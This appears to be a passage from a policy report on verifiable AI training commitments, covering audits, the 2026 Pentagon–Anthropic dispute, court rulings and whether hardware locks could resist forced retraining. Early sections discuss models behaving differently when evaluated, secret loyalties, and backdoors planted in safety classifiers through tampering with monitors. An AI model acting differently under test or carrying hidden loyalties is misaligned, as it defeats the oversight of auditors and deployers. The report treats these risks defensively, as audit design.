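| The objective rewards the wrong behaviour | No | Comparing the grading code with the written policy, and testing the model before and after training |
| The declared data teach harmful behaviour | No | Screening the complete dataset, and doing so again when screens improve |
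| The model has a secret loyalty | No | Testing a list of plausible principals against similar people or organisations, and examining the model's internal workings |
| The deployed system alters the model's answers | No | Testing the live service, and proofs of inference that cover hidden instructions and filters |

Models can sometimes detect that they are being evaluated and act differently, which weakens all the tests of behaviour. Examining a model's internal workings might avoid this problem. In their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues propose looking for signs that a model gives one person or organisation a special role in deciding what to do. They acknowledge that these signs may be difficult to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about that person or organisation, and that a loyalty with a very narrow trigger may leave fewer of them.

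Monitoring the model in use is another safeguard. According to the agenda, robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. But the monitor is often a trained model too, and someone with access to the training systems could tamper with both. The agenda cites research in which 32 fine-tuning examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of performance that adversarial testing could miss it. So a developer that proved how it trained its main model but not its monitors would leave an important gap. The agenda recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a source independent of the systems being evaluated, and that developers restrict access to the training systems for everyone, including executives.

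Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one in service. Liang and colleagues' method for proving a test score could help, since it ties the score to committed weights. For the tests in the table, a developer could publish the hash of the audited checkpoint and later prove that replies came from it. The results would apply only to that version of the system. If the developer changed the weights, a filter or the hidden instructions, auditors would need a record of the change to identify and repeat the tests it could affect.

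## Could a bound developer refuse an order to retrain its model?

An audit describes the model a developer chose to release, so it helps little if a government later orders the developer to change that model. The most prominent public case of such pressure began in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to use emergency powers against Anthropic.

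### What the Pentagon demanded

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

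In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems if it preferred another supplier.

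Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, held that the military must be able to use AI for every lawful purpose and that no company should be able to veto military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

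That demand might not have required retraining, because the two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. But Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* cites a senior Defense official who described the idea as forcing Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Adapting the model could have included retraining.

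The public record contains no formal order to retrain Claude; the government chose to stop using it rather than compel Anthropic to change it. In its account of the facts, the district court mentions the Defense Production Act only as a spoken warning from Hegseth. After Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them six months to phase it out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label.

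### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon based its label on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the law at issue covers covert sabotage by an adversary, which is very different from openly refusing a contract term. She pointed out that only days earlier Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* expected the government to appeal.

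The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached the opposite result under a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the label, and on 25 September it upheld the label by two votes to one. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its operation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so Anthropic's open refusal was enough. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for people who deliberately subvert a product by deception.

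The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned article that quotes the appeals ruling at length, the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism, while the majority concluded that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a term it considered essential.

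The appeals ruling stands for now, but Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

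### Why the judges discussed training

The Pentagon told the courts it feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's guardrails or weights, or disable the model during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. It also explained that it cannot update Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace the old one.

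This did not reassure the appeals court. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority was therefore worried about future training runs, which a binding scheme would cover.

Binding might have helped the government here. According to Lawfare, one of the government's concerns was undisclosed guardrails that enforced the company's private view of morality. If Anthropic could have proved which data and objective it used to train each version, the Pentagon would have had better grounds for ruling out undisclosed guardrails. This is an inference, since neither side is known to have proposed such a proof. The proof also would not have shown how the model would behave.

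The same ruling could also count against binding. If a supplier's motive is irrelevant, a developer that locked its training to preserve certain refusals might become a supply-chain risk because of the lock, even if it had announced the lock openly. No court has considered that question.

### What the Defense Production Act might allow

The day after Hegseth met with Amodei, Rozenshtein (2026) examined the threat in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief in support of Anthropic.

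The main section of the Act lets the president move government orders to the front of a company's queue, a power the government uses regularly. It also lets the president require a company to accept and perform a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence. Presidents used the allocation power to ration metals during the Korean War but have rarely used it since, so courts have had little chance to define its limits.

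Rozenshtein's analysis depends on whether the government wants a product the company already supplies or a new one. Some agencies think the Act lets them order things a company does not normally make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest appeals court, replies that Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The regulations partly support Baker, because a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

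A court could rule either way on an order for the existing Claude without the two restrictions. The government could argue that only the terms of sale would change, not the weights, and could cite the allocation power's broad wording about conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Rozenshtein thinks the wording arguably favours the government.

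An order to retrain Claude would be harder to defend because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. But a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges are sceptical when the executive bases claims to vast powers on ambiguous wording. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently used this doctrine to strike down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs.

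Forced retraining would also raise a First Amendment question. If a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, an order to remove guardrails would compel it to express values it rejects. Rozenshtein considers the question unsettled. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far the principle extends.

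However strong these arguments are, few companies would simply defy an order, because the Act carries criminal penalties. Rozenshtein expects that Anthropic would have complied under protest and immediately asked a court to block the order, which a court can do within days. The government might also get what it wanted without issuing an order, since a company that cannot predict how a court would rule has a reason to give in.

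The compulsion powers may have lapsed since then. When Rozenshtein wrote, the Act's most recent extension ran through September 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), published in October, announces up to $150 million for oil refineries under Title III of the Act, so the administration still considers at least that part usable. But Title III provides funding, and the powers Hegseth seems to have had in mind are in Title I, so the announcement does not show whether Congress renewed them.

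### What happened when Apple could not comply

A developer ordered to retrain a bound model might say that it cannot comply. Apple has given this answer about encrypted phones and backups, with mixed results.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. The best-known case concerned a phone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Apple had no tool to get past the phone's passcode protections, so the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write one. The Justice Department argued that Apple had deliberately raised the barriers blocking a lawful warrant. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case in March 2016 after finding another way into the phone.

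Apple did win a ruling in New York, even though it was able to help. The phone ran older software, and Apple could extract some of its data, as it had for investigators before. The magistrate judge refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to give courts the authority to order such help. The same argument would be weaker against the Defense Production Act, which, as Rozenshtein points out, expressly grants a power to compel.

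The British government targeted the design itself. British law lets ministers issue secret notices that require a company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025, newspapers reported that the government had used this power to demand access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts most of a user's iCloud data with keys Apple does not hold. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off. The passwords in iCloud Keychain, the service whose access cards Apple had destroyed, remained end-to-end encrypted.

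So Apple's inability to hand over data did not end the governments' demands. In San Bernardino, the FBI demanded new software instead, and in Britain, the government targeted the encryption itself. The inability still had some value. Apple never wrote the software the FBI wanted, and when it removed a well-known feature in Britain, users could see that their protection had changed, even though the government's notice was secret.

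### How binding would change an order to retrain

No court is known to have ruled on an impossibility defence for AI training, so its prospects can only be inferred from the Apple cases, the wording of the Act and the limits of the hardware.

A developer could use the defence that it is unable to comply only if its scheme prevents retraining, because a scheme that only produces evidence leaves it able to retrain. If the weights work only on approved chips, under rules the developer cannot change alone, it can truthfully say that it is unable to alter that model.

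The date the developer adopted the lock would probably matter too. American courts generally do not punish people for failing to do the impossible, but they are less forgiving of someone who created the impossibility to avoid an order. A lock adopted years earlier to protect the weights from thieves would look better to a court than one adopted a week after a threat.

A lock could also strengthen the developer's argument under the Act. If nobody can modify the existing model, the government has to ask for one trained from scratch, which looks even more like a new product. That would also take far more work, since fine-tuning an existing model can require a tiny fraction of the data that pre-training does. Without a lock, a small team might finish the retraining before a judge had reviewed the case.

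The timing of the Anthropic case shows why delay could be useful. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days. Lin's first order came 27 days after the deadline, and her final ruling came after six months. A three-month lock that began on the day of the deadline would still have been in force at her first order but lapsed before her final ruling.

Binding might also make compliance visible. If a government secretly ordered a developer to retrain its public model, the new version would lack a valid proof linking it to the published commitments, and customers who checked would notice. Retraining a military version would be easier to hide. Claude Gov is already separate from the commercial product, and the Pentagon could run a retrained version on classified systems where no outsider could ask for a certificate. A government could also order whoever holds the signing keys to certify the altered model.

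| What the government might do | If the scheme only produces evidence | If hardware locks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Order changes to the existing model | The developer can comply but cannot honestly certify the result as the original | The developer cannot comply unless the other signatories agree or someone breaks the hardware |
| Order a separate new model | No obstacle | No obstacle if the developer has chips outside the scheme, but much more work |
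| Seize the weights | No obstacle | The weights are unreadable on other chips while the encryption holds |
| Ban the binding | The developer stops issuing proofs | The developer removes the lock from future models, or leaves the market |
| Use another supplier | No obstacle | No obstacle |

The lock protects best against an order to change the existing model and against seizure of its weights, but even in these cases a government has better means of attack than most adversaries. Petrie and Aarne think nation-states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. A government could also demand the keys from the other signatories or order the chip maker to help.

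A government whose order is refused may find it easiest to change suppliers. In February, Axios reported that Claude was the only AI model in the military's most sensitive systems, and quoted a Defense official saying the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because it needed the company. But xAI had recently signed a contract for classified work, and the Pentagon was speeding up talks with OpenAI and Google. A lock on Claude would have preserved its training, but the Pentagon could still have used a different model for surveillance or autonomous weapons.

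A lock would not have protected Anthropic's business either. The company told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A developer facing losses that large may choose not to renew its binding when the current term ends.

### Who decides that an order is improper?

People disagree about whether a developer should be able to resist its government in this way at all.

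Hegseth complained that Anthropic wanted control over military decisions that belong to the president and the officials who answer to him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the appeals court's majority likewise held that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. Rozenshtein also wants elected representatives to set the rules, but he wants Congress to do it. He argues that the threat against Anthropic would never have arisen if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons.

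From this point of view, a technical lock is more objectionable than a restrictive contract, because Congress can override a contract by passing a law but cannot decrypt weights if nobody has the key. A company could also use a lock to escape legitimate regulation. For example, it might say it cannot obey an order to remove a dangerous capability from its model, and present this inability as a safety feature. The Justice Department made a similar complaint about Apple's encryption.

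Those who want limits reply that governments can break the law too, as Lin found this one had. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called for firm limits on the abuse of AI within democracies. There is also a practical argument for making retraining difficult. An unlawful order to spy on or fire on citizens normally takes many people to carry out, and some may refuse. A model retrained to obey would weaken that check.

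The Anthropic dispute fits neither argument neatly. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, and Anthropic objected to surveillance partly because it thought the law allows too much of it. An order to retrain Claude for those uses would have contradicted Anthropic's stated limits without necessarily being unlawful. If every such order counts as improper, a company can restrict its government by publishing a commitment first. If only unlawful orders count, the company has no protection until someone with authority has ruled on the law.

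A developer can judge an order quickly but has its own interests to protect. Courts are more independent, but they are slow and may defer to the military. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the label, citing its reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict. Even so, a short lock that gives a court time to rule seems easier to defend than a permanent one, because it delays an elected government without overruling it.

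Congress could answer some of these questions in advance. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that a defence bill pending in July would prohibit the government from labelling a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms. As described, the bill would protect a company that refused contract terms, but not one that had received an order under the Defense Production Act.

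If a lock needs several signatures to open, the signatories decide whether a retraining order can be carried out. An American government that ordered the retraining could put pressure on American signatories as easily as on the developer. Foreign signatories would be harder to pressure, but they would be deciding whether the United States may change an American company's model, and American voters could not remove them.
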